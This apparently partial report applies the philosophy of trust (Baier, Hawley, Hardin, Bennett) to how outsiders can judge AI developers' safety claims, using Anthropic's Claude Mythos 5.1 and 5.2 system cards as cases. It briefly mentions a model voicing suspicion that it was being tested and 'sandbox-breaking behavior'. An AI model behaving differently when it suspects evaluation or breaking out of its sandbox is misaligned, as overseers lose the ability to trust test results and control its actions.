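# When to trust an AI developer on its track record, and when to verify instead

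## What is the difference between trusting a company, relying on it and checking it?

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish the results. People outside the company see little of this work. They can take the developer's word, judge the developer by its past conduct, or have somebody check its claims, and they can easily mix these approaches without noticing which they are using.

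On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It also rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its makers did not intend), which it had rated very low in July.

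A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the tests it ran and their results. The thresholds in it come from the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if they appear. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. An outside assessor is a person or organisation that examines a developer's models, claims or practices but isn't employed by the developer. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested Mythos 5.1 as an outside assessor, and its findings on AI research agreed with Anthropic's. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment on new weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "highly concerning". The post agreed that the model probably fell short of the threshold, but it relied on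 public evidence that came from Anthropic.

So an outsider had two reassuring findings from one company, in one document, with very different support behind them.

### Reliance and trust

Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will perform, whatever the reason. This does not require certainty. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, says that one only needs to plan on the thing happening. People rely on alarm clocks, chairs and each other in this way.

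Trust is narrower than reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier illustrates the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on any good will towards them. Baier adds that "we can still rely where we no longer trust". After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, for example, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they can count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits.

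A business that buys access to Claude might reason like those customers and expect Anthropic to test carefully because a disaster would ruin it. That reasoning may be sound, but it applies only where Anthropic fears the consequences, so it gives the business no grounds to expect candour about a fault that nobody else would ever discover.

Baier holds that good will separates trust from reliance, while other philosophers point to something else, such as a commitment. This report uses "trust" to mean reliance that leaves the other party discretion over something one values, and whose failure can be a betrayal and not just a disappointment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives an example from Katherine Hawley. A colleague who misjudges quantities always brings too much lunch, and you eat the leftovers. If she brings less one day, you go hungry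 but have no complaint. If the two of you had arranged to eat together, you could fairly expect an apology. Likewise, people who rely on a developer's published test results have a complaint when it stops publishing them if it had promised them in a safety framework, but not if it merely happened to publish them.

Karen Jones, another philosopher whom the encyclopedia quotes, thinks that only things with wills can be objects of trust, but she defines "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, though not machinery. On her view, one can rely on Claude's safeguards, which are machinery, while trusting Anthropic to maintain them.

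Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, and trust is an attitude of the party that trusts, so either can exist without the other. Being trustworthy requires at least the competence and the willingness to do what one is trusted to do. A developer may be willing but lack the competence. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Compared with other recent Claude models, it more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. An entirely honest company could therefore report a low risk and be wrong.

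From outside, a failure of competence and a failure of will can look the same. In one test of Mythos 5.1, which involved modelling and designing RNA sequences, the model could use one million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), worth about $50 at the price of Fable 5.1. Human participants had two to three hours. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources, and expresses concern that the model would have scored higher with a larger budget. The review accuses nobody of wrongdoing, and a reader of the system card cannot tell whether the small budget was a considered choice, an oversight, or a convenience.

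### Who trusts a developer, and with what

People usually trust a company with particular things, not with everything. Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. On this analysis, anyone who says they trust a developer must also say what they have given it the power to harm. B has discretion in how to look after C, within limits that B must understand without being given a list. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way even if he meant well.

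In the September case, C, the thing entrusted, was among other things the public's safety from new kinds of weapon, and Anthropic had wide discretion. It chose the model's budget and how many experts to consult (possibly fewer than ten, by the reviewers' reading, with three giving feedback on chemical weapons). It also decided what result would count as crossing the threshold, which may have been its largest discretion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted Anthropic's verdict on biological weapons but complained that nobody outside the company could say what higher number would have changed it. As with the purple nursery, a developer could exceed the discretion it was given, because a public that lets it test a model has not also let it decide how much risk the public should run.

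Other parties have other things at stake with the same company.

| Who must decide | What they entrust to the developer | What they leave to its discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Their data, and the decisions they base on a model's answers | How it handles the data; which requests it blocks |
| Investors | Their money | How it weighs safety against revenue; how it describes its risks, within the law |
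| Staff | Their work and good name | What it does with a warning that one of them raises |
| Rivals | Their market position, if they slow down because it has promised to | Whether it really slows down |
| Regulators | The soundness of decisions that rest on its reports | What it tests, and how it writes up the results |
| The public | Safety from misuse and accidents, mostly without having agreed to anything | When a model is safe enough to release |

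An investor can sensibly trust a developer with money while a regulator declines to trust its reports, just as someone may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. The developer may also tell them different things. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally did not double the pace of its AI research, which is the threshold in its safety framework. According to Mowshowitz, a day after the release it updated its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, to tell investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the first is about an existing model and the second is about future ones, though Mowshowitz thinks the company had already crossed the threshold. Still, a member of the public who read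 only the card would have formed a different impression from an investor who read only the filing.

### Monitoring and verification

People who trust accept some vulnerability, and they naturally want to reduce it by watching the other party or restricting what it can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more they do this past some threshold, the less they trust. The entry cites the economist Partha Dasgupta, who placed trust "before one can monitor the actions" of others. Baier later included the idea in her account of trust, and in a note to *The Possibility of Sustaining Trust* (1994) she described trusting as a willingness not to control and monitor the trusted.

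Not every precaution counts as monitoring in this sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home after work but then secretly follows in another car, and so no longer trusts the friend. A parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance still trusts the teenager. Following the car reduces the chance of a betrayal, while insurance reduces only the damage if one occurs. If a business builds its product on Claude, keeping a rival's model in reserve is like buying insurance, whereas insisting on reading Anthropic's internal test records before every release would be like following the car. A negligible amount of monitoring plausibly leaves trust intact, but philosophers have not established how much is too much.

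None of this is an argument against monitoring. A regulator that inspects a company more and trusts it less loses something only if the trust was worth having or the inspections make the company behave worse.

Verifying a claim means establishing that it is true with evidence that does not depend on the word of the party making it. Verification applies to claims, while trust and monitoring apply to parties. An inspector can therefore monitor a company for years through reports the company writes without verifying anything, and a laboratory can repeat one test and confirm one number without monitoring the company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is closer to the laboratory's work. The firm writes its own safety tests, keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, runs new models on them and publishes the results. By November 2026 the tracker had reports on 78 models.

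Such tests can check some claims but not others. Gray Swan's measures of chemical and biological misuse record how often an attack breaks through a model's safeguards, but Anthropic's finding on new weapons was about what a capable team could do with the model's help. Most outsiders could not have tested that themselves, because Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. The low rating for misalignment is even harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, supports the rating with eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which an assessor with access could at least probe. Another is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that it has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong, and it is hard to imagine a test that would confirm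 this.

An outside check may also include some of the company's own claims. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, and one of the findings Mowshowitz quotes from METR's summary begins "Anthropic reports that" and describes the model's gains on AI research tasks. That finding is still the company's testimony, even though an assessor has repeated it.

### Warranted trust, credulity and misplaced distrust

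The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which trust can be warranted. Trust is justified if it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded if the trusted party is trustworthy. Trust can be one without the other, as when someone trusts a skilful fraud on good evidence or an honest firm for no reason.

Someone who looked at Anthropic's evidence in July 2026 might have accepted its rating of misalignment risk as very low. By September the company had raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. That person's trust may still have been justified, because justification depends on the evidence available at the time. Whether it was well-grounded depends on what they had trusted Anthropic to do. The revision counts against the company if they had trusted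 it to get the rating right first time, but it is roughly what they were counting on if they had trusted it to rate the risk honestly and correct itself when it learned more.

Credulity is trust given without adequate grounds, or kept despite evidence against it. Someone who trusts a firm with a record of unreliability has trusted badly even if the firm does what was expected this time. Philosophers of testimony have long disagreed about how much support a bare statement provides. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to believe a speaker, while their opponents hold that she may believe what she hears unless there is reason to doubt it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner thinks the problem stems from a conflict of interests, because hearers want the truth and speakers want to be believed. Mona Simion answers that a speaker can want hearers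 both to have the truth and to believe her.

Both descriptions fit an AI developer, because it sells the model whose risk it is rating and will also suffer if the rating proves badly wrong. The dispute matters less here than one might expect, because even those who think a hearer may believe a speaker by default make an exception when there is reason for doubt, and a seller's interest in the rating may be such a reason.

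It can be reasonable to trust someone before the evidence supports it. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It transfers poorly to a developer's claims about weapons, because the parents risk their own car, whereas misplaced trust in a developer could harm people who never agreed to take the risk.

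Misplaced distrust also does harm. It wrongs the party being distrusted, and it deprives the distrustful of knowledge they could easily have had. With companies, the second harm seems greater. Much of what outsiders know about dangerous capabilities comes from developers' own admissions, some of them unflattering, and anyone who dismisses everything developers publish has to dismiss these too. For example, Mowshowitz relates in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI, another large developer, reported in November 2026 that its model GPT-6.2 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework and was its first external release to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

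Someone can withhold trust from a company without distrusting it, and leave the question open until better evidence arrives. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 seem to have been in roughly this position on new weapons. They thought Anthropic's finding was probably right, but they wanted someone else to check it.

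## When is trust acceptable, on Annette Baier's account?

In *Trust and Antitrust* (*Ethics*, pp. 231–260), the moral philosopher Annette Baier sets separate standards for whether trusting is reasonable and whether the relationship is morally decent. She observes that conspiracy and exploitation thrive on trust just as justice and fellowship do, so people can have good reason to trust each other in a relationship that ought to end. On her account, an outside check of the kind the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 wanted would settle only part of the question of whether trust is acceptable.

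### Reasonable trust

Baier's basic condition is that reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other party's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference (p. 235). Anyone who doubts that a company can have good will can replace good will with another motive and keep the rest of the condition.

The two alternatives demand different amounts of evidence. Suppose a developer opened last month. Outsiders have no reason to expect it to harm them and no reason to expect it to look after them, so they meet the looser alternative but not the stricter one. The philosopher Lars Hertzberg, in *On Being Trusted*, complains that Baier treats the two as more or less equivalent. He favours the looser one, because he thinks people need special reasons to be suspicious of someone but not to expect honesty. For example, people look for an explanation when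 a stranger lies about directions, but not when the stranger tells the truth.

Baier restates the condition in terms of competing motives (p. 254). Trust is rational if the truster has no reason to suspect that the other party has "strong and operative motives" that conflict with what the truster expects of it. Trust can remain rational even when such suspicions arise, as long as the truster is confident that other motives will outweigh them.

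A developer wants to earn revenue and release its models before its rivals do, and either motive could conflict with slow testing or a frank report. Outsiders therefore have a reason for suspicion from the start. They are less like Hertzberg's traveller than like a traveller who asks for directions from someone who owns a hotel on one of the roads. They need positive grounds for thinking that the developer will put safety first when it conflicts with commercial motives.

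A developer may not merit trust just because it also wants the public to be safe. Baier gives the example of a father who leaves his children in their mother's care. She says he would be foolish to do so if the mother had a radically different idea of their healthy development. Similarly, a developer may sincerely believe that the quickest route to powerful AI is also the safest. Someone who believes the opposite has a reason not to trust it with the choice of route, even if it means well.

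### Proper trust

Baier adds two "plausible conditions for proper trust", also on page 235. The trust must survive both parties becoming aware of it, and the trusted party must have had some chance to accept it, refuse it or warn the other that it is unacceptable. She includes the chance to refuse because people are sometimes trusted without wanting it or knowing about it.

Developers publish safety frameworks and system cards partly to be believed, so they can hardly object to being trusted in general, though they can still refuse trust on particular matters. When Anthropic admitted that Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested, it was in effect warning readers not to rely too heavily on the test results. A reader who ignored that warning would have less reason to complain if the results proved misleading.

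Baier states no matching condition for the party that trusts. In the case of AI, that party is the public, which has had little chance to refuse, because a released model can affect people who have never used it. The closest situation she describes, on page 259, is that of people in an unjust system who cannot move what they value out of their enemies' reach. They have to "act as if they trusted", although they feel a proper distrust. Some of the public's apparent trust in AI developers may be like this. If people carry on with their lives while a company runs risks on their behalf, that is poor evidence that they trust it.

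### Sensible trust in a rotten relationship

Baier builds her moral test on the example of the father and mother (pages 253 to 255). The father is an old-fashioned husband who gives his wife discretion over the children's daily care. If they want roughly the same things for the children, or if he has reason to think she knows better, he is sensible to defer to her, as Baier defers to her plumber. Then he begins to suspect that she is raising their daughters to overthrow men like him.

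The husband could send the children away to school. But suppose his wife would lose her children and her income if he caught her betraying his trust. Then he can be fairly sure she will behave, and it is sensible for him to keep trusting her while watching her more closely. She has good reason to keep his trust, or to hide any betrayal well. Each may suspect that the other would do harm if there were no penalty, but the arrangement can still last for years.

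On Baier's account, a husband's reliance on his wife counts as trust only while she has some good will towards his aims. If he concludes that only fear keeps her to her duties, he is merely relying on his threats. He should then reduce her discretion to almost nothing, because she could use it to work against him unnoticed.

A truster who relies on threats and a trusted party who relies on concealment may both be acting sensibly, but Baier says that "something is morally rotten" in either case. She generalises this into what she calls an expressibility test, by which a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew of the reliance. A wife who learns that her husband is counting on her fear or servility will start to lose them, and a husband who learns that his wife is counting on his gullibility will become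 less gullible. But someone who learns that others are counting on her love, professional pride or concern for a common good will usually keep it, and it may grow stronger.

The words "to the extent" make this a matter of degree. A relationship can rest partly on pride and partly on gullibility, and the more it rests on gullibility, the worse it is.

In Baier's example of a marriage, the husband has most of the power and makes threats, while the wife conceals things. Baier leaves open whether the wife is within her rights, and says that betraying trust can even be praiseworthy where the relationship perpetuates tyranny or injustice (p. 253). An AI developer can also conceal things from the public, but it lacks the excuse of weakness because it is both the trusted party and, in most respects, the stronger one.

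### What a developer and the public count on in each other

Baier says on page 240 that one can trust a firm or a nation as well as a person, so her test should apply to a developer. The table lists some qualities the developer and the public might rely on, though a particular developer may rely on only a few of them.

| Quality | Who counts on it | Would it survive disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' professional pride | The public | Yes, and knowing that others count on it may strengthen it |
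| The developer's own stake in avoiding a catastrophe | The public | Yes, though the two may disagree about what makes one likely |
| The developer's fear of lawsuits | The public | Partly: it may behave better, or make itself harder to sue |
| Public ignorance of how to build a weapon or defeat a safeguard | The developer | Yes, since most people would agree to it |
| Public ignorance of how weak the evidence of safety is | The developer | No |
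| Public readiness to forgive accidents | The developer | Doubtful, if the forgiveness goes only one way |
| A public feeling that nobody can stop AI anyway | The developer | Probably not, since people who knew might organise |
| Staff silence | The developer | It depends on why the staff are silent |

Fear of lawsuits is a mixed case. Baier expects that a person "of normal pride" who finds that others rely on her fear will look for ways to use her discretion to escape the threat. A company could do the same even without pride, by putting less in writing, wording its reports so that no sentence is clearly false, or settling claims on condition that the other side keeps quiet.

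Baier allows that fear is sometimes proper. On page 256 she says that it must play some role when we trust the police to do their job effectively and our fellow citizens to refrain from open crime. Trust in these cases would be less stable without it. By analogy, the public can openly rely on a developer's fear of punishment for forging a test result, a plain wrong that a court could recognise. But forgery is only a small part of what could go wrong. Whether a team searched hard enough for a dangerous ability is a matter of judgement, and Baier holds that anyone who leaves another party any discretion has to trust that party and cannot rely on fear alone. In *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures of 1991, she adds that if someone does what others trust her to do only because she would suffer if caught not doing it, those who learn this have good reason to stop trusting her, even if they go on relying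 on her.

Baier's other exception covers some trust that relies on ignorance. Citizens trust intelligence and security officers even though they know the officers keep secrets from them. A developer could claim the same exception for withholding the details of a pathogen or a method of getting past its safeguards. To pass the test, it would have to disclose that it was relying on the public's ignorance, but not the secret itself. Anthropic's redacted *Risk Report* did something like this, since readers could see that the company had withheld something. A developer that left out an awkward result altogether could not admit this and expect to keep the trust that depended on the omission.

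The comparison with security officers has a limit. Baier says that whether a kind of reliance is offensive depends on the goods at stake and on the other relationships between the parties. In a democracy, security officers answer to a government that citizens can vote out and that can demand to see the secrets, whereas a developer may keep its secrets from everyone with a duty to the public.

Staff silence could pass or fail Baier's test, depending on the reason for it. If researchers keep quiet about a method because it would help people who want to build weapons, the developer can say so publicly. If they keep quiet because they would lose valuable shares by speaking, the developer has a reason to hide the arrangement. Outsiders often reassure themselves that someone inside would have spoken up if anything were badly wrong, and they would no longer find this reassuring if they knew what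 staff would lose by speaking.

### Good intentions and exceeded limits

A party could pass the expressibility test and still go beyond what it was entrusted to do. Baier's babysitter, who painted the nursery purple, had no motives he needed to hide. Baier gives a more unpleasant case on pages 237 and 238. A woman looks around a library, judges the few people there to be harmless and walks in among the shelves. One of them seizes her from behind, frightening but not hurting her, and explains with apparent sincerity that it was for her own good, to teach her to be more careful.

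If the same stranger had shoved her out of the way of falling books, she would have thanked him, even if he had bruised her. She had trusted him with her peace and safety at that moment, but he had taken charge of her long-term safety, which was none of his business.

A developer would do much the same if it withheld a worrying result to prevent a panic, or exposed everyone to a risk because it expected them to benefit later. It might mean well and might even be right about the outcome, but it would have made a decision that nobody had entrusted to it.

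Outsiders may find it hard to tell when this has happened. Baier points out that a surgeon or plumber who has been careless, or worse, can pretend that the failure was an honest use of discretion. She says that trusting people with discretion therefore includes trusting them not to mislead us about how they used it (p. 240). A developer that makes a poor decision about a test but describes the decision accurately has kept that part of the trust.

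### Trust and contract

Baier wrote the paper partly to oppose moral philosophers who treat every obligation as a kind of contract. She argues that contracts suit people of roughly equal power who can spell out what they want from each other, and that much of life is not like that. A reader for the journal objected that her own test reintroduced contracts, since it seemed to require the parties to state the terms of their trust.

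She replies on page 257 that a contract spells out the services each side owes, while her test leaves them vague. Under her test, each side's reliance on the other's state of mind, such as love, fear or ignorance, has to survive being made explicit. She grants that her test generalises one feature of contract morality, the rule that fraud or duress invalidates an agreement.

The distinction helps in thinking about safety frameworks, which look somewhat like contracts. Baier remarks that nobody makes a plumber promise not to plant explosives in the basement, and that a customer who could list the acceptable ways of clearing a drain would have to be a competent plumber herself. Similarly, if the public could list every test a developer ought to run, it would not need to trust the developer's judgement about testing. Keeping to the letter of an agreement is also not enough to make someone trustworthy.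 Baier calls Shylock, the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, untrustworthy even though he broke no agreement, because he ignored the unwritten understandings that go with one. A developer could likewise follow its framework to the letter after setting the thresholds so high that no model would ever cross them.

### Weaknesses in the account

Baier admits two defects on page 258. The first is that her test covers only pairs, although how far one party trusts another depends on all its other relationships. Suppose a developer's staff say nothing about a weak test because they expect an outside assessor to notice it, while the assessor doesn't look closely because it expects the staff to speak up. Each may be relying on the other's professional pride, which survives disclosure, so their relationship passes Baier's test. The public is still badly protected, and nobody would discover this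 by examining each relationship separately.

The other defect, which Baier admits, is that the test fits brief encounters poorly. Baier had in mind relationships of medium length, in which each party has time to learn what the other counts on and to react. Someone who asks a chatbot one medical question has no such relationship with its developer. Baier also admits that the test fits trust between generations poorly, so it offers little to people not yet born, who may have to live with what developers do now.

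It is also unclear how a truster should use the test. Internalists hold that trust is justified only if the truster has access to the reasons that justify it. Externalists hold that it can be enough for the trust to have the right causes, whether or not the truster knows them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Baier's test as externalist, because it concerns what actually keeps the relationship going and because trusters often could not find that out without ceasing to trust. The entry objects that externalist theories excuse people from having reasons of their own even when trusting makes them seriously vulnerable. This objection matters to a regulator, which has to defend its decisions in public. But Baier offers the test as a moral one, and she deals with the truster's reasons in her conditions on pages 235 and 254. A regulator that meets those conditions can explain why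 it relied on a developer, whatever the test would show about the relationship.

Baier doubts that people should apply the test often. Trust, she writes, is "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even when the roots are healthy (p. 260). She suggests that it may be wiser to apply the test only where some distrust already exists, but admits that holding back is a very risky bet on the justice of the whole system. Some distrust of AI developers already exists, so her concern gives little reason not to apply the test to them.

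Hertzberg's main objection is that Baier looks at trust only from the truster's side. He recalls a scene from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* (1950), in which the principal of a reform school hands a 50-peso note to Pedro, a boy from a street gang, and sends him on an errand. Pedro takes this seriously because the principal has no particular reason to trust him. If Pedro had thought the principal was only calculating the odds, he might have taken the errand as an invitation to outwit him. Hertzberg concludes that the more a relationship rests on outside evidence, the less it is one of trust, and that Baier has this backwards.

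He may well be right about how it feels to be trusted, and a developer's employees might respond to unearned confidence as Pedro did. But as soon as Pedro leaves the school, a member of the gang robs him, so his sense of obligation, though real, does not protect the money. People who depend on a developer need to know what pressures it will face as well as how its employees will feel about being trusted.

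A related complaint is that Baier gives little help to anyone deciding whether to trust. According to *Baier's Hume*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, her analysis does not address choice and deliberation because it begins with trust that nobody chose. Baier does think that infants trust without deciding to, and that adults cannot trust at will just because someone says "Trust me!" But a regulator can choose whether to rely on a developer's report, and Baier's conditions for reasonable trust apply to that choice even if the regulator does not come to feel trust.

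### What Baier changed in 1991

By the time of the Tanner Lectures, Baier had largely given up the test. In a footnote on page 154, she calls it her "erstwhile" test and says it was unusable, as she had already recognised in 1986. She adds that it assumed that people understand human motives, including their own, better than they do.

This is a serious problem when applying the test to a company, where hundreds of people with different motives may contribute to one decision. But several items in the table involve arrangements that an outsider could identify, such as an agreement that keeps staff quiet or an omitted result. One can ask whether a developer could announce such an arrangement and still keep the trust that depends on it. This question is narrower than Baier's test, and she does not propose it, but it avoids her objection because answering it does not require knowing why the developer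 made the arrangement.

In the lectures, Baier also changes what people should consider first when they begin to examine their trust. She says they should start with the enterprise it serves, since the members of a death squad may be perfectly trustworthy to one another (p. 110). Someone who believes that nobody should be building more powerful AI would therefore have no reason to be reassured by a developer's complete openness, because greater trust would only help the developer build it.

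Baier also turns from judging people's motives to designing the positions they hold. Her example is the American president, who faces a two-term limit, a watchful press, a Congress with its own powers and historians who will one day read the archives. Baier thinks such a position makes its holder more trustworthy than the same person would be with unlimited power. For an AI developer, this would mean first asking what its chief executive can decide alone and who would find out, and only then whether the executive is sincere.

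At the end of the lectures, on pages 173 and 174, Baier tentatively suggests a new general standard. It may be appropriate to trust people who welcome a more equal distribution of power, help the less powerful and give up their own dominance. When these people ask others to wait for an explanation, they have reasons that the others will eventually recognize as good. Her model is a parent who tells a child "One day you will understand" and is raising the child to be an equal.

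A developer might meet this standard by giving outsiders the means to contradict it, for instance by publishing its test methods or supporting laws that would bind it. It would do worse if it asked for patience year after year while outsiders became less able to question it. Baier thinks people can judge such cases fully only in retrospect, once enough of the accounts are in. Waiting for hindsight suits parents and children better than the risks developers test for, because it might take a disaster to show that the trust was misplaced.

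## What could make a company trustworthy if it has no goodwill?

Baier uses good will to distinguish trust from reliance, but people disagree about whether a company can have good will. In 1986 she was willing to speak of trusting a firm or a nation. Katherine Hawley notes in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017) that by 2013 Baier explicitly said her account could not easily cover organisations.

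Even between people, it is hard to explain trust as reliance on good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. We trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Karen Jones, who once held a version of Baier's view, gave it up because she could not settle what "good will" meant. Friendly feeling is too narrow a definition, but if the term also covers conscientiousness and the like, it means only having some positive motive. The problem is worse for companies, since hardly anyone expects friendly feeling from a company, and "some positive motive" might be a wish for higher revenue.

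### Do companies belong among the things people trust?

Hawley thinks people would lose little if they stopped distinguishing trust from reliance when dealing with groups and asked only whether a group was reliable.

Hawley suggests treating a group's statement like a reading from a complex machine. A spokesperson is responsible for doing her job properly, but she does not vouch for the truth of what she reads out. The people who design, run and maintain the machine are responsible for its accuracy, even though none of them personally asserts what it shows. On this view, a sensible reader of a system card asks how reliable the process that produced it is.

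If the reading is wrong, there are still people to blame. Someone who finds graffiti on her front door resents whoever wrote it, even if she never learns who, but she doesn't resent the wind that blows litter into her garden. Similarly, readers of a misleading report can resent the unknown individuals who helped produce it. A lobbying firm is a harder case, because its staff may be doing their jobs well exactly when they mislead the public. Hawley answers that people can blame those who set the firm up or keep it going.

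She also explains why we need the word "trustworthy" for individuals. We can't require other people to be reliable in everything, so we need a way to mark the particular things in which they owe us reliability. Institutions are different, she says, because we can require them, or at least the public ones, to be reliable in whatever matters to us. The argument is weaker when applied to AI developers because most of them are private companies. Outsiders have no general claim on a private company's reliability, so they still need to know what it owes them. Hawley does not regard her arguments as conclusive.

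Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts that Hawley has shifted the burden of proof and tries to meet it. He imagines a town where people hear that a factory is polluting the water. They can test the waste water themselves, read the evidence the company has given to the regulator, or take the company at its word. If they take its word, the company may be deliberately misleading them, a risk the waste water itself doesn't pose. Hawley's comparison with a machine seems to leave out this risk, because a faulty thermometer doesn't give wrong readings on purpose.

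Hawley could reply that certain individuals chose the words. But Bennett points out that confidence in an institution can survive a complete change of staff. Bennett adds that people can doubt an institution while thinking well of everyone who works there, because they expect its internal workings to hinder the staff. Likewise, an AI developer may employ careful and sincere researchers, but that does not show that it will act on what they find.

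Hawley and Bennett disagree less about blame. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in which 11 workers died, many people were angry with BP itself. Some philosophers think such anger is misdirected, because blame is meant to make the wrongdoer feel the pain it has caused and a corporation feels nothing. Others reply that a corporation can have something that functions like guilt. Bennett thinks Hawley's doubts about blame have merit, but he denies that trust depends on resolving them. In his view, trust requires only that a group can make commitments, act on them and respond to reasons that other people give it. Any company that signs contracts can make commitments, but companies differ in how reliably they act on them and respond to reasons.

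Bennett also notes that a long-running American survey of trust in government includes a question about whether the government is run for the benefit of all the people or for "a few big interests". This suggests that people care about an institution's motives as well as its performance, though Hawley could say that they should ask only about performance. If she is right, anyone who feels betrayed by a company should complain about its executives, but would still want to know what would make the company keep its word.

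Suppose a developer promises to stop training if its tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Stopping would be expensive and might let a rival get ahead. Outsiders would not see the tests or the training.

### An interest in keeping the relationship

The political theorist Russell Hardin bases trustworthiness on self-interest instead of good will. Under his "encapsulated interest" account, you are trustworthy to me if your own interests include looking after mine, usually because you want our relationship to continue. Festenstein (2020) stresses in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* that wanting the same thing is not enough. If a developer halts because its own staff would die in an epidemic, its interests merely coincide with the public's. It meets Hardin's definition only if it halts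 because it wants to keep dealing with the people its model would endanger.

An outsider would judge this by what the developer stands to lose with those people. Its biggest customers may be free to leave if it breaks the promise, or it may need the same regulator's approval again next year. Hardin expects the truster to make a rough estimate and correct it as evidence comes in. The estimate would differ from one group to another. The developer wants to keep its relationship with a hospital that pays for the model every month, but it has no relationship with a farmer who has never used the model, though an engineered disease could kill him too. The developer's interest in a relationship also lasts only as long as it needs the other party.

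The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a sexist employer as a counterexample to Hardin's definition. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. They have an interest in his not seeing them this way, but because they don't know that he does, he can ignore that interest and still keep them. He fits the definition, yet the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

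A developer could treat the public in a similar way. If it wants to keep the relationship, it has a reason to protect the interests whose neglect people would notice. They would notice if it announced that a model had crossed the threshold and then carried on training, but probably not if it searched less thoroughly for the dangerous ability, so that no test showed a crossing.

### A commitment, kept for whatever reason

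Hawley's own theory of trust between individuals doesn't depend on good will or self-interest. On her account, you trust a developer to halt if you believe it has a commitment to halt and you rely on it to meet that commitment. The developer is trustworthy in this matter if it meets the commitment, whatever its motive. The commitment can be to someone else. If your daughter's friend promises to take her home from a party, you can trust the friend to do it. Likewise, a citizen can trust a developer to keep a promise it made to a government.

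On the same account, people distrust a developer if they think it has committed to halting but they will not rely on it to do so. If it has made no such commitment, they can decline to rely on it without distrusting it.

The main evidence here is the promise itself. An outsider would ask whether it is still in force, who can change it and with how much notice, and what the company did when earlier commitments came due. Festenstein favours a commitment account for politicians and officials because people can argue in public about what someone in a given role has committed to. People could similarly argue about whether a promise to "halt training" allows the company to keep refining the model that crossed the threshold, or to start on the next one.

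In *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security* (2020), Kirton argues that trust and commitment do not always go together. His example is a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The veteran had been in the water for about twelve hours when a destroyer arrived and rescued the officers first, although they were relatively safe in lifeboats. He and the other men clinging to his raft had to wait another six or seven hours, and some of the enlisted men drowned. He understood the procedure the rescuers were following, but he still felt betrayed, and he found this more traumatic than the enemy attack.

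A defender of the commitment account can say that the veteran felt betrayed but that nobody had betrayed him. Kirton replies that a theory of trust has to explain the feeling. The defender can also suggest that the navy had an unspoken commitment to save everyone, but Kirton thinks this is ad hoc, since the stated procedure cancelled any such commitment. Kirton instead thinks the veteran felt betrayed because people who trust need to matter to others for their own sake, and he had learned that he was expendable.

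The defender's first reply is fairly good for someone deciding whether to rely on a company, because that person mainly wants to know what the company can be held to. But the case shows how little a kept commitment may be worth. Suppose the developer's promise contains a published exception that lets training continue if a rival is about to cross the same threshold. If the developer uses the exception, it breaks no commitment, but people who had read every word of the promise might still conclude that it regarded them as expendable.

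### A response to being counted on

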